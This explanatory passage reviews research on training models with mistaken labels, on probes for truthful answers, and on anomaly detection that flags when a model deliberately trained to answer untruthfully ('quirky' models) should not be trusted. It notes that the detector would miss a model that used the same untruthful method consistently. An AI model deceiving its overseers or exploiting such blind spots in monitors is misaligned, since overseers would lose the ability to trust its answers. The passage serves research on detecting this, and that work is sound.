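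Fine-tuning a model on labels that contain mistakes can teach it to reproduce those mistakes. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at the best moment would have increased the recovered share of the performance gap by 15 percentage points. But they could identify that moment only by checking against correct labels.

One substitute is to measure a method on questions that people can answer and hope that the result holds for questions they can't. Burns and colleagues give two reasons this may be too optimistic. Future models may be much better at predicting human mistakes than today's large models are at predicting the mistakes of small models. Today's models may also have read human answers to many of the test questions during pretraining, whereas the text would never have contained knowledge that no person has. To partly check the second concern, they took a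 stronger vision model that had previously seen no category labels and trained it on labels from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The stronger model still became considerably more accurate than AlexNet.

The quirky-model experiments use the same substitute when they train on easy questions and test on hard ones. The 75% result is encouraging, but Mallen and colleagues could calculate it only because they knew the answers to the hard questions. If a probe failed on questions that nobody could answer, its outputs might look just as plausible. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could stay hidden until they caused serious harm. One of their stress tests was to detect malicious computer commands after training on sets that were at least 99% safe. Only a probe trained on a separate, easy set of labelled statements exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter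 model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one, and nobody could have told which of the two to trust without labels.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's answers shouldn't be trusted. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and flagged any prompt whose outputs were far from it. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob's prompts. This method needs correct labels only for easy questions, but it doesn't recover the right answers to the questions it flags. It would also fail if a model used the same untruthful method on every question, because none of the probe outputs would be unusual.
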